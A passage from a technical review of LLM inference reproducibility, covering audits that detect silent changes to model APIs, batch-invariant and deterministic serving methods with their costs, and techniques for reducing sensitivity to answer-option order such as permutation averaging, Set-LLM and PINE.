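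Checking only whether answers are right can miss other changes. The two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing* compares whole answers from two sources. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character, then checks whether answers from the same source are more similar to each other than to answers from the other source. Shuffling the answers between the sources shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The two sources can also be the same service at different times, so the test could compare answers from quiet and busy hours.

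With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test detected quantized models and watermarked models (whose text contains a hidden statistical pattern) with a median power of 77.4%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Its power was much lower when the only difference was 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, so it may also miss the small rounding differences that batching causes.

In the summer of 2024, an audit with this method flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a false-positive rate of 1% per test. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

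*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that passing does not prove that an endpoint serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the samples it was given. Repeated prompts can also make a service seem more stable than it is. For example, Fireworks AI, one of the audited providers, disclosed that it used semantic caching, which can reuse a stored answer for a similar request.

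### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities) along with the text, and these make small changes in behaviour easier to detect. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 90% to 85%, a user who sees only the text needs hundreds of samples to notice, but one who sees the probability may need only a few.

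In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) test whether a model has been altered by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token. The token's log-probabilities vary between requests, partly because of other requests in the batch, so the test compares averages over several requests and uses shuffling to estimate how much they would differ by chance. They tried it on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. The table compares it with two other methods. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs are for one check an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

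| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions, marked right or wrong | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Equality testing did worse here than in its original evaluation, probably because many of the alterations were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when the difference between two adjacent 24-hour windows was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. When they had asked providers about earlier suspected changes, no provider confirmed any, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

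This alarm rule would miss a daily effect of load, because each window covers a whole day and a shift that recurs every afternoon would affect both windows equally. The student could look for such an effect in the same kind of data by comparing afternoons with nights. She would still miss any change that does not affect the first token, such as a provider making answers shorter at peak times, which Chauvin and colleagues mention as a possibility.

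In one study, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Access can also change during a study. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made one-token probes impossible there.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output text. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely output. To find them, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model gives one answer instead of a mixture of two. Of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt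 among the first 2,000 tried.

On altered open models, the method reached a detection score of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Equality testing, even when adapted to temperature 0, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

A single border input gives many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples will all be the same 25% of the time, which looks as if the tie had been broken. In their live test, the researchers therefore combined up to five prompts and reported only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests from one Mistral model to another.

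Border inputs should also be sensitive to load, since rounding can decide a near-tie. A server that always calculated the same logits and broke ties in the same way would always give the same answer to the same prompt at temperature 0. The mixture of answers therefore suggests that something outside the prompt affects the output, unless the service breaks ties at random. The student could check whether the mixture shifts between night and afternoon. The live test can't show this because it sampled only once every 24 hours.

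### Separating load from updates and experiments

Providers can change a model without telling its users. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month test of one endpoint would have about a one-in-five chance of including a change. The rate varied widely between providers, and the researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

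Suppose an update lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 60% on a Wednesday. If the student collected all her night-time answers before that day and all her afternoon answers after it, she would wrongly attribute the 10-point drop to load. She can prevent this by collecting answers every night and every afternoon. A drop caused by an update then lasts through the following nights, while a drop caused by load should reverse each night. She can also leave out Wednesday's answers and analyse the periods before and after it separately.

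Experiments by the provider are harder to detect. It may give a new version to a random tenth of its accounts, or to each account for only part of the day. If the student sent her night-time questions from one account and her afternoon questions from another, a difference between the accounts could look like an effect of load. Using the same accounts at both times prevents this, and using several accounts shows whether the pattern holds across them. Neither step would help if the provider ran its experiment only in the afternoon.

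Even if the student found a clear daily pattern, they would not know its cause. The provider might be using larger batches, sending requests to other GPUs or switching to a compressed copy of the model. All three would make the answers depend on load, but they need different fixes, and the student would need the operator's logs to tell them apart reliably.

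## How can outputs be made independent of load?

An operator can stop batch size from changing answers by using batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in a fixed order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on having AI agents write kernels, also requires that a request's output not depend on the other requests in the batch or on its position among them. Its definition assumes that the hardware and software stay the same.

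In a typical language model, three operations add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines Lab explains how to make each batch-invariant.

### Normalisation and matrix multiplication

Normalisation rescales the row of numbers that represents a token. The usual formula divides each number by the square root of the row's mean square, so the chip has to add up the squares of all the numbers in the row. If a single core adds up each row, a larger batch doesn't change the sums, because each core finishes one row before starting another.

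Small batches are harder because standard kernels split rows across cores to keep every core busy. With 4 rows and 100 cores, the simplest batch-invariant kernel assigns one core to each row and leaves the other 96 idle. Thinking Machines Lab considers this tolerable because a small batch finishes quickly.

To multiply matrices, a kernel divides the grid of results into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which calculates all its sums from start to finish. With tiles of 128 by 128, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 tiles, which would leave 50 of the 114 cores idle on the H100 chips that Gond and colleagues used. A standard kernel would split the sums to use those cores, but a batch-invariant kernel keeps the same tile size and instruction for every batch.

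Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel was about 20% slower than the standard library, cuBLAS, and the gap was wider in very small batches. Gond and colleagues measured a larger gap on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, where a batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below cuBLAS's 527 trillion. They attribute the gap partly to newer chip features that the kernel did not use, so better programming could presumably close some of it.

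### Attention

Attention needs the most care, because the server may also process a text in different pieces.

Suppose the model is generating the next token of an answer and the key-value cache holds 1,000 entries. With only one new token to process, the kernel has to split the cache among several cores to keep them busy. A standard kernel first calculates how many splits it needs and then divides the cache evenly, so four splits would have 250 entries each. In a fuller batch, two splits of 500 entries might be enough, and the kernel would then group the numbers differently when it adds them.

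Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the splits and lets their number vary. With a size of 256, the 1,000 entries form three splits of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries always fall after entries 256, 512 and 768, regardless of server load or text length. Always using four splits would not work, because if the server processed the same token as part of a 2,000-token text, each split would hold 500 entries and the token's sum would again be grouped differently.

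The kernel must also treat cached and new entries the same way. In the earlier example of 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, the server can write the new entries into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always reads 128 entries in four blocks.

Where a server splits a long prompt can also depend on the other prompts it is processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, with a split size of 2,048. After the first prompt, there is room for 2,192 tokens of the second. SGLang normally fills all of this room, which cuts the second prompt's second split short at 144 tokens. In deterministic mode, it stops at 2,048 and leaves the remaining room unused, so the first prompt's length no longer affects where the second is split.

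### What batch-invariant kernels cost

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with answers of 90 to 110 tokens. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a later one with a better attention kernel took 42.

LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported an average slowdown of 34% with its two faster attention kernels and advertised this as an improvement on Thinking Machines Lab's 62%. The two tests used different requests and hardware, so the figures are not directly comparable. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) tested much larger models and found far greater slowdowns. The table converts all the results into the extra time needed for the same work.

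| Test | Serving program | Models | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | vLLM | Qwen3-8B | 62% |
| LMSYS, two faster attention kernels | SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 24–46% |
| LMSYS, Triton attention kernel | SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 45–55% |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B | 32–56% |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | up to 285% |

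The last figure corresponds to a 74% loss of throughput (the number of tokens the server generates per second). Matrix multiplication caused most of the slowdown. In one test, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones.

Users of a busy service can experience a larger slowdown than these figures, because requests queue up when the server is slower. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 12 requests per second, its deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, the median rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds.

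This overhead may shrink. *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant decoding with two kernels and reports negligible overhead. Xin and colleagues claim near-standard speed for Detent, which chooses among several batch-invariant kernels independently of the batch.

### Support in vLLM and SGLang

Operators can switch on batch invariance in both programs with a single setting. As of November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. An earlier version of that document required NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer, but the current one also covers the older A100 generation and some AMD and Intel chips. vLLM's developers have checked that the feature works with more than 40 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gpt-oss-120b, and models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Other models may also work.

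SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* mode supports three attention kernels. Two can reuse the cached beginning of an earlier prompt in this mode, but the third, FlashInfer, cannot. The mode did not support mixture-of-experts models when it launched in 2025, but the documentation now includes a set-up for one, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Batch invariance can fail on some hardware even when it is switched on. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp* describes a vLLM test that compares the outputs from processing four tokens at a time with those from processing one at a time, under greedy decoding. The outputs should match when batch invariance is on, and they did on other hardware, but they sometimes differed on NVIDIA's L4 chips. Operators therefore need to run such a test on the hardware that will serve users.

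### Position invariance

Full batch invariance may be more than a server needs. Most standard kernels are already position-invariant, meaning that a request's result does not depend on its place in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues define this for a kernel $F_n$ that processes a batch $X$ of $n$ requests. For every reordering $P$,

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

Reordering the requests in a batch reorders the results and changes nothing else. The numbers computed for the student's physics question stay the same if it moves from place 3 to place 7 in a batch of 32, but they may change if the batch grows to 33.

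Some kernels lack even this property. Thinking Machines Lab mentions stream-k, a form of matrix multiplication that splits the sums differently in different parts of the grid. When several GPUs share a model, they also have to add up their partial results, and ring all-reduce, a common method, adds them in an order that depends on a number's position.

If the fast standard kernels are position-invariant, an operator can keep them and control the batch size instead. Gond and colleagues do this only when checking an answer, while Zhao and colleagues do it throughout generation.

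### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42 (Gond et al.) generates tokens at full speed in ordinary batches, then checks them in a fixed-size calculation. This works because rounding rarely changes a token.

Suppose the check covers four tokens at a time. The server first processes the student's prompt without batching it arbitrarily with others, which gives a reliable first token, $T_0$. It then generates three candidates, $T_1'$, $T_2'$ and $T_3'$, in whatever batches the load produces. For the check, the same model processes $T_0$ and the three candidates in one pass and calculates which token should follow each. These are the reference tokens $T_1$ to $T_4$.

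If all three candidates match, the server accepts them and also gets $T_4$, which the check has already calculated. If the second candidate differs from $T_2$, the server keeps $T_1$, replaces the second candidate with $T_2$ and discards the third, which followed a wrong token. It then continues from $T_2$. Every check produces at least one new token.

Even when the tokens match, the fast calculation may have left slightly different numbers in the key-value cache, which could change a later token. The server therefore overwrites the cache entries with those from the check. At the end of an answer, it adds dummy tokens to keep the check at its full size.

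A request marked as deterministic is guaranteed to get the same tokens in every run with the same sampling settings. The user receives only tokens that the check has confirmed or produced, so load affects how long the answer takes but not what it contains. The check requires position-invariant kernels, because a discarded token shifts the starting point of all later checks, and the same token may then be at a different position within the check. The guarantee also requires attention without splits, a fixed order for adding results between GPUs, and random numbers that do not depend on the batch.

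Checking more tokens at once is more efficient per token but wastes more work when a check fails. In an online test with Llama-3.1-8B, the server regenerated 6.8% of tokens with checks of 32 tokens and 46.4% with checks of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches of several answers together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

LLM-42's main advantage is that it checks only the requests that need determinism. When one request in a batch of 11 needed determinism, SGLang's batch-invariant mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 reached 911. However, the LLM-42 prototype pauses all requests during a check and can't reuse the cached beginning of one conversation for another.

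The two teams disagree about how LLM-42 performs when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their offline tests, where it was 6% slower. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels, and report that it discarded 18% of tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gond and colleagues regenerated at most 11% offline. The models and workloads differed, and each team compared its own method with a rival's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 45% figure is so high because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a tiny difference can send a token to another expert and change the calculation much more than rounding does.

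### Keeping the batch the same size

CoRun, the method of Zhao and colleagues, prevents the differences. The server processes each prompt alone, so no other prompt can affect how the kernels divide the work. Every generation step then uses a batch of exactly 256 places. If only 200 requests are active, dummy tokens fill the other 56.

The method also computes attention without splitting the cache during decoding, and adds up the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order. Finally, it assigns random numbers to each request rather than to a place in the batch, so a request that moves from place 40 to place 12 continues with its own sequence.

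The guarantee is

$$Y(x,s;\mathcal{C},p,a)=Y(x,s;\mathcal{C}',p',a')$$

where $Y$ is the answer to prompt $x$ with random seed $s$. The other requests $\mathcal{C}$, the place $p$ and the order of arrival $a$ may all change. The model, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs sharing the model must stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that two runs, $A$ and $B$, start out identical and that each step keeps them identical. Let $z_t$ be everything the server stores for the request before step $t$, namely the text so far, the cache, the sampling settings and the state of its random number generator.

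1. The server processes the prompt alone in both runs, so every kernel receives the same numbers in the same shape. Both runs therefore begin with the same state, $z_0^A = z_0^B$.
2. Suppose the states are equal before step $t$. Both runs now use a batch of 256, although the request may have a different place and different neighbours. Position-invariant kernels give it the same logits in either place, provided the neighbours' values never enter its calculation.
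3. The request also has the same random number in both runs. Equal logits and equal random numbers give the same token, so $z_{t+1}^A = z_{t+1}^B$.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers the whole answer. The proviso in step 2 must be assumed separately, because position invariance does not guarantee it. For example, a kernel that subtracted the batch average from every request would treat all positions alike, but each result would still depend on the other requests in the batch.

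The experimental check was small. For each of three models, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts alone and then in a batch of 32, with at most eight tokens per answer. Identical text would be weak evidence at that length, since even the ordinary Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is a much more sensitive test.

CoRun generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It was usually slower than standard vLLM, mainly because it processes prompts one at a time, which makes later requests wait. In one test with 256 requests arriving at once, it generated no further tokens for the first 30 seconds while it processed the prompts.

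CoRun's gain was smallest on a realistic mixture of requests, where a few long answers kept running after the others had finished and most places held dummy tokens. With one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels in batches of more than 64 places. CoRun therefore suits large offline jobs better than a chat service whose traffic rises and falls.

### What load can still change

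All of these guarantees assume that the rest of the system stays the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same inputs gave identical bits when they also used the same GPU model, software versions, number of GPUs per calculation, and format and kernels for any quantization. Moving requests to another type of GPU at busy times could therefore make answers depend on load again.

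The number of GPUs can affect the output because each GPU computes part of a sum, and these partial sums are then added together. Two partial sums give the same result in either order, since $a+b$ and $b+a$ round to the same number, but with four the order can change the result. vLLM now fixes the order for a given number of GPUs, except for some unusual model sizes. Moving from two GPUs to four can still change the result because the terms may be grouped differently.

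Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, a method that Zhao and colleagues describe, solves this problem with a fixed tree of additions. For eight numbers, the tree could be

$$((a+b)+(c+d))+((e+f)+(g+h))$$

Two GPUs can each calculate half of this expression, or four can each calculate one pair. Both arrangements perform the same additions in the same groups.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a request's output can depend on the contents of other requests in its batch if experts have capacity limits or if tokens can borrow experts loaded for other tokens. Batch-invariant kernels and dummy tokens cannot fix this. An operator has to remove the limit or the borrowing, or make each request's routing independent of the rest of the batch.

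Batch-invariant kernels would not prevent routing faults, such as the one that affected Claude in 2025. An operator who wants answers to be fully independent of load must also keep the model, its precision and its reasoning settings the same at all hours.

All the methods above are for models that produce text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that batching also changes the output of text-to-image models, but it reports that no equivalent remedy is known to have been evaluated for them.

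### Why higher precision is not enough

More digits make rounding differences smaller but don't remove them. The imaginary three-digit chip gave two different sums for 1230, 4 and 4. A four-digit chip gives 1238 in either order. But if the first number is 12,300, the four-digit chip gets 12,300 when it adds from left to right and 12,310 when it adds the two 4s first.

This is why FP32 reduced the number of changed texts in Yuan and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate them. FP32 numbers also take twice the memory of 16-bit ones. A fixed order of addition gives identical results at any precision, even three digits.

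### The same wrong answer every time

A fixed order makes results repeatable without making them more accurate. If the three-digit chip always adds from left to right, it gets 1230 every time, although the other order comes closer to the exact sum.

The same applies to whole answers. Suppose that, under greedy decoding, rounding leads a model to answer the physics question correctly in 60% of batches and incorrectly in the rest. With batch-invariant kernels, the student will get the same answer every time, and it may be wrong. Without them, asking again could have shown her that the answer was uncertain.

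Sampling can still reveal a model's uncertainty if each attempt uses a different random seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user chooses another, so a tester who sends a question ten times without changing the seed gets ten copies of one answer. The copies may look like strong agreement but contain no more information than a single attempt. With a new seed for each request, the answers vary again, but load no longer affects their probabilities.

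Batch-invariant kernels removed every flip in Kadadekar's test. With them, a refusal that a tester sees should hold for every user who sends exactly the same prompt with the same settings. But an attacker who finds a wording that gets a harmful answer could also rely on it to work every time.

### Who gains most from determinism

The case for exact agreement is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. A program called the sampler writes the answers quickly, and another called the trainer recalculates their probabilities and updates the model. Many training methods assume that both programs assign the same probabilities, but the programs use different kernels, which round differently.

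These differences can build up over a long answer. Let $d_i$ be the trainer's log-probability for token $i$ minus the sampler's. The trainer's probability for the whole answer, divided by the sampler's, is

$$w = \exp\left(\sum_i d_i\right)$$

If every $d_i$ were 0.001 over 4,096 tokens, $w$ would be about 60. If their signs were random instead, the differences would mostly cancel, and $w$ would typically be within about 7% of 1.

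Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The first ignored the mismatch between sampler and trainer, and the model's scores collapsed partway through. The second weighted the answers to correct for the mismatch and trained smoothly. In the third, the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit, and training was smooth without a correction. Exact agreement is therefore not the only remedy, though one run of each kind is too few to tell how often such a collapse occurs.

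Batch-invariant serving alone does not make the sampler and trainer agree exactly, because the trainer must use matching calculations too. DeepSeek-V4 uses kernels built to match across training and serving. LMSYS reports two complete training runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves, which also required a deterministic trainer, including an older attention kernel for the backward pass. These runs show that a researcher can repeat an experiment exactly, but LMSYS still listed exact agreement between sampler and trainer as future work.

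Testing and auditing benefit more directly. An engineer who changes a serving program can run the same prompts before and after, and any difference must come from the change, not the batch. An auditor can rerun a recorded request and compare the results without reconstructing which other requests shared its batch. Both tasks may involve few enough requests that the extra processing time is small.

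The slowdown is harder to justify for ordinary conversation. A service that needs 100 GPUs would need about 134 to handle the same traffic at LMSYS's average slowdown, and about 385 at the worst slowdown in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Most users would see no benefit, because services usually sample their answers at random and batching has no clear tendency to make answers worse. The operator could probably help them more by using the extra computing power for longer reasoning or a better model. LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

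## How can dependence on irrelevant context be reduced?

With batch-invariant serving, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt at any server load. The answer can still change when a student lists the same answer options in another order, because the model then receives a different prompt. Several methods can completely remove dependence on order, but most methods for unrelated text and typing errors only reduce the model's dependence on them.

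### Averaging over every order

Suppose the student's program asks the physics question once for every possible order of the options, then averages the model's scores for each speed, whichever letter it had. Let $x$ be the question as she wrote it and $G$ the set of all reorderings. After reordering $g$, the model gives the four speeds the scores $f(gx)$. The program calculates

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx)$$

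If she had written the options in another order, $hx$, the result would be

$$F(hx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(ghx)=F(x)$$

because applying $h$ and then each $g$ in turn produces the same set of orders. The average is therefore exactly invariant to the order of the options, as long as the model always gives the same prompt the same scores.

Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so this takes 24 calls. A cheaper version uses only the four rotations. Starting from 2, 4, 6, 8, they are

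- 2, 4, 6, 8
- 4, 6, 8, 2
- 6, 8, 2, 4
- 8, 2, 4, 6

The student gets the same average from any of these four starting points. But if she swaps the first two options and starts from 4, 2, 6, 8, the program uses four entirely different orders and may reach a different answer. The 24 possible orders form six such groups of four, and the average is guaranteed to stay the same only within a group.

When a program shuffles a question's answer options and takes a vote across the different orders, it has to map each letter back to its option before counting. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Symmetrization* on 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% with the options in their original order and 94.6% with a vote over 16 random orders. It scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing, when they counted the letters without mapping them back.

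Averaging removes the dependence on order but can make a model less accurate. Suppose the model chooses 8 m/s in 15 of the 24 orders and the correct answer, 6 m/s, in the other nine. A single call in a random order is right 37.5% of the time, but a majority vote over all 24 is always wrong. Tahmasebi and Weber saw this when they asked models whether small graphs contained a cycle. The models tended to answer "yes" whatever the order, even for graphs without a cycle, and voting was less accurate than a single greedy answer.

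### Using fewer orders

Twenty documents have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so no program can try them all. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that a random sample can come close to the full average. With $m$ random orders, the variation that remains, as a share of the model's original variation between orders, is at most

$$\frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|G|/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky sample. To guarantee that the variation falls by half with 95% confidence, this formula requires about 1,290 orders for 20 documents. For four options it requires 176, which is pointless when there are only 24. In practice far fewer may be enough. In their tests on graphs, the remaining share was close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so four random orders would halve the variation.

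Sampling more answers to the original prompt can't replace reordering it, because the extra answers don't show what the model would do with other orders. Tahmasebi and Weber asked Qwen2.5-7B to count the links in graphs of 24 points. A vote over 16 answers to one version of each graph was right 81% of the time, while a vote over one answer to each of 16 reordered versions was right 92% of the time. In another comparison on the same task, the figures were 83% and 100%.

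Reordering helped only when the model's answers depended on order and the combined answer was better than a typical single answer. Across 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, reordering did significantly better than repeated sampling in 24 and significantly worse in 3.

### Fixed orders and templates

A program can also remove order dependence with a single call by sorting the options first. If it always lists the speeds from lowest to highest, the model receives the same prompt whichever order the student used. Similarly, an application can remove differences in users' formatting by putting every question into one template with fixed separators and labels.

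This assumes the program can recognise the parts of the prompt and put them in a standard form. If one user writes "6 m/s" and another writes "six metres per second", sorting won't make their prompts identical.

If a developer uses one fixed prompt template, any weakness in it also affects every prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. The developer therefore has to test several templates before choosing one, and test again when the model changes.

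Ok and Lee found that putting the passage before the question usually works better. If the passage has to come last, repeating the answer options after it recovers part of the loss. So does step-by-step reasoning, which cut the average gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points.

Removing the letters that label multiple-choice options can also make a model less sensitive to the order of the options. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 191 questions with the options in every order. When the model chose a letter, it picked the same option in every order on only 17.3% of the questions. When they removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of each option, the figure rose to 61.3%. The model's choice still changed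 with the order on the other 38.7%, so the letters are only part of the problem.

### Models that treat a list as a set

Sorting and averaging leave the model unchanged, while other methods change how it processes a list so that the order has no effect.

A model gets information about order from position codes, which number the tokens, and from the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Cheng and colleagues showed that both have to change to make a model's answers less dependent on the order of the options. They tested LLaVA on 75 of the image questions, and it chose the same option in all 24 orders for 49.3% of them. Changing only the position codes lowered this to 20.0%, and changing only the mask lowered it to 26.7%. Changing both raised it to 96.0%, but average accuracy fell from 38.9% to 32.4%.

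*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) starts every option at the same position. If the question ends at position 30, the first token of each option gets position 31, the second gets 32, and so on. After the options, the numbering resumes where it would be in an ordinary prompt. Tokens in the question and within an option can draw on each other in both directions, but tokens in different options can't.

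That last restriction preserves which words belong to the same item. Suppose a prompt contains the notes "Anna drinks tea" and "Ben drinks coffee". If both notes used the same positions and every token could draw on every other, the model could not distinguish them from "Anna drinks coffee" and "Ben drinks tea", because both pairs contain the same words at the same positions.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering the items can't change the output of a model that uses their Set-LLM design. They had to fine-tune existing models to work with it, which took one to four hours on one chip for each test. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% on ARC-Challenge over all orders, but it answered only 26.9% of the questions correctly in every order. With Set-LLM, it scored 65.0% on both measures, compared with about 60% for a majority vote over all orders. Across five models of up to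 8 billion parameters and four tests, Set-LLM beat the majority vote in 16 of 20 cases while using a single call.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that needs no training. PINE allows attention in both directions between the documents in a prompt. It then calculates how strongly each document would attend to the others without position codes, and places the most relevant ones nearest to it. Since this ranking depends only on the documents' content, their original order no longer matters.

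Wang and colleagues report that PINE improved Llama-3-70B's accuracy at judging pairs of reasoning answers from 78.9% to 87.6%. The gain is probably smaller. Without PINE, the model scored 87.8% when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second, so it should score about 84% when the order is random, not 78.9%. For Llama-3-8B, the same calculation reduces a reported gain of 8.1 points to 0.2. When Llama-3-70B answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20.

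PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing to judge two answers and eight times as long to process 20 documents. A developer could run two answers in both orders in a similar time, so PINE is more useful for long lists, which have too many possible orders to try them all.

### What these guarantees cover

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a chip may add numbers in a different order when the items move. With shared positions and no attention between options, LLaVA gave consistent answers to 93.3% of Cheng and colleagues' 75 questions in BF16. This rose to 100% in FP32, or in BF16 with a fixed order of addition. Neither FP32 nor a fixed order helped the unmodified model. Egressy and Stühmer also used 32-bit precision in their tests.

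Preventing a model from using one item while processing another can lower accuracy when the task requires comparing them. On the reasoning pairs, Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% with a method that separates the two answers and 73.4% with PINE. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they treated an image and the question about it as the two items. Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on one test rose from 56.5% to 79.9% when the model could use each item while processing the other.

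Separation suits tasks where each item can have its own score. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) uses it for recommendations, so each product's score depends only on the product and the shared user information.

Someone also has to tell the program which items are interchangeable. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues point out in *RoToR* that real lists often mix items whose order matters with items whose order doesn't. For example, "None of the above" makes sense only after the other options. They also warn that a model may perform worse when its position codes differ from those in its training.

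All these designs deal only with order, so adding an unrelated document to the set may still change the answer. They also require access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial API don't have.

### Telling the model to ignore order

An API user can still write instructions, but these aren't guaranteed to work. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) describes a test in which three models had to find the most common label among 2,000 items. Reminding them to count every item changed accuracy only slightly. Suggesting that they count in groups helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most, but the effect varied with the order of the items. Having the models write their own instructions lowered overall accuracy for all three.

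A model can correctly state that order is irrelevant and still be affected by it. Rezaee calls this the difference between describing a property and computing with it. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) gives one reason. To put a shuffled list back in order, a model must move information from later positions to earlier ones, and the causal mask prevents this. When the researchers removed the mask, accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect.

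### Correcting a measured position bias

If a model tends to favour option A, a developer can measure the preference and subtract it. The simplest version assumes that the score for the option in place $j$ is

$$\ell_j = r(c_j) + b_j$$

where $r(c_j)$ depends only on the option's content and $b_j$ only on its place. The developer estimates $b_j$ from questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

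Suppose A normally gets a bonus of 0.4 and the other letters get none. On the physics question, the model gives 3.1 to A (2 m/s) and 2.9 to C (6 m/s). Subtracting the bonus leaves A with 2.7, so the program chooses 6 m/s. But the bonus may differ between questions. If it were only 0.1 here, A would still score higher than C without it, at 3.0, and the correction would have changed the answer only because it subtracted too much.

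The preference can also vary between tasks, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did, so a correction measured on one task may be far too small for another. Even a correction that balances how often the model picks each letter may leave the flip rate almost unchanged, as reasoning did for Llama-3.1-8B.

If the formula were exactly right, averaging the scores over four rotations would remove the bias without anyone measuring it, because each speed would appear once under each letter and receive the same total bonus. The result would be the same for all 24 orders. In practice, rotations don't guarantee this because an option's score can also depend on which options come before it.

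Correction is harder for open-ended text, where there is no short list of answers to compare. Wang and colleagues tried a calibration method on judging tasks and got useless responses. They attribute this to the method's assumption that every token should be equally likely when there is no real question.

### Filtering or rewriting the context

The most direct remedy for irrelevant text is to delete it before the model answers. If the filtered prompt is exactly what it would have been without the extra text, the answer can't depend on that text. A simple rule can sometimes achieve this. For example, an application can remove last week's error logs when the user asks about today's weather, because that question never needs them.

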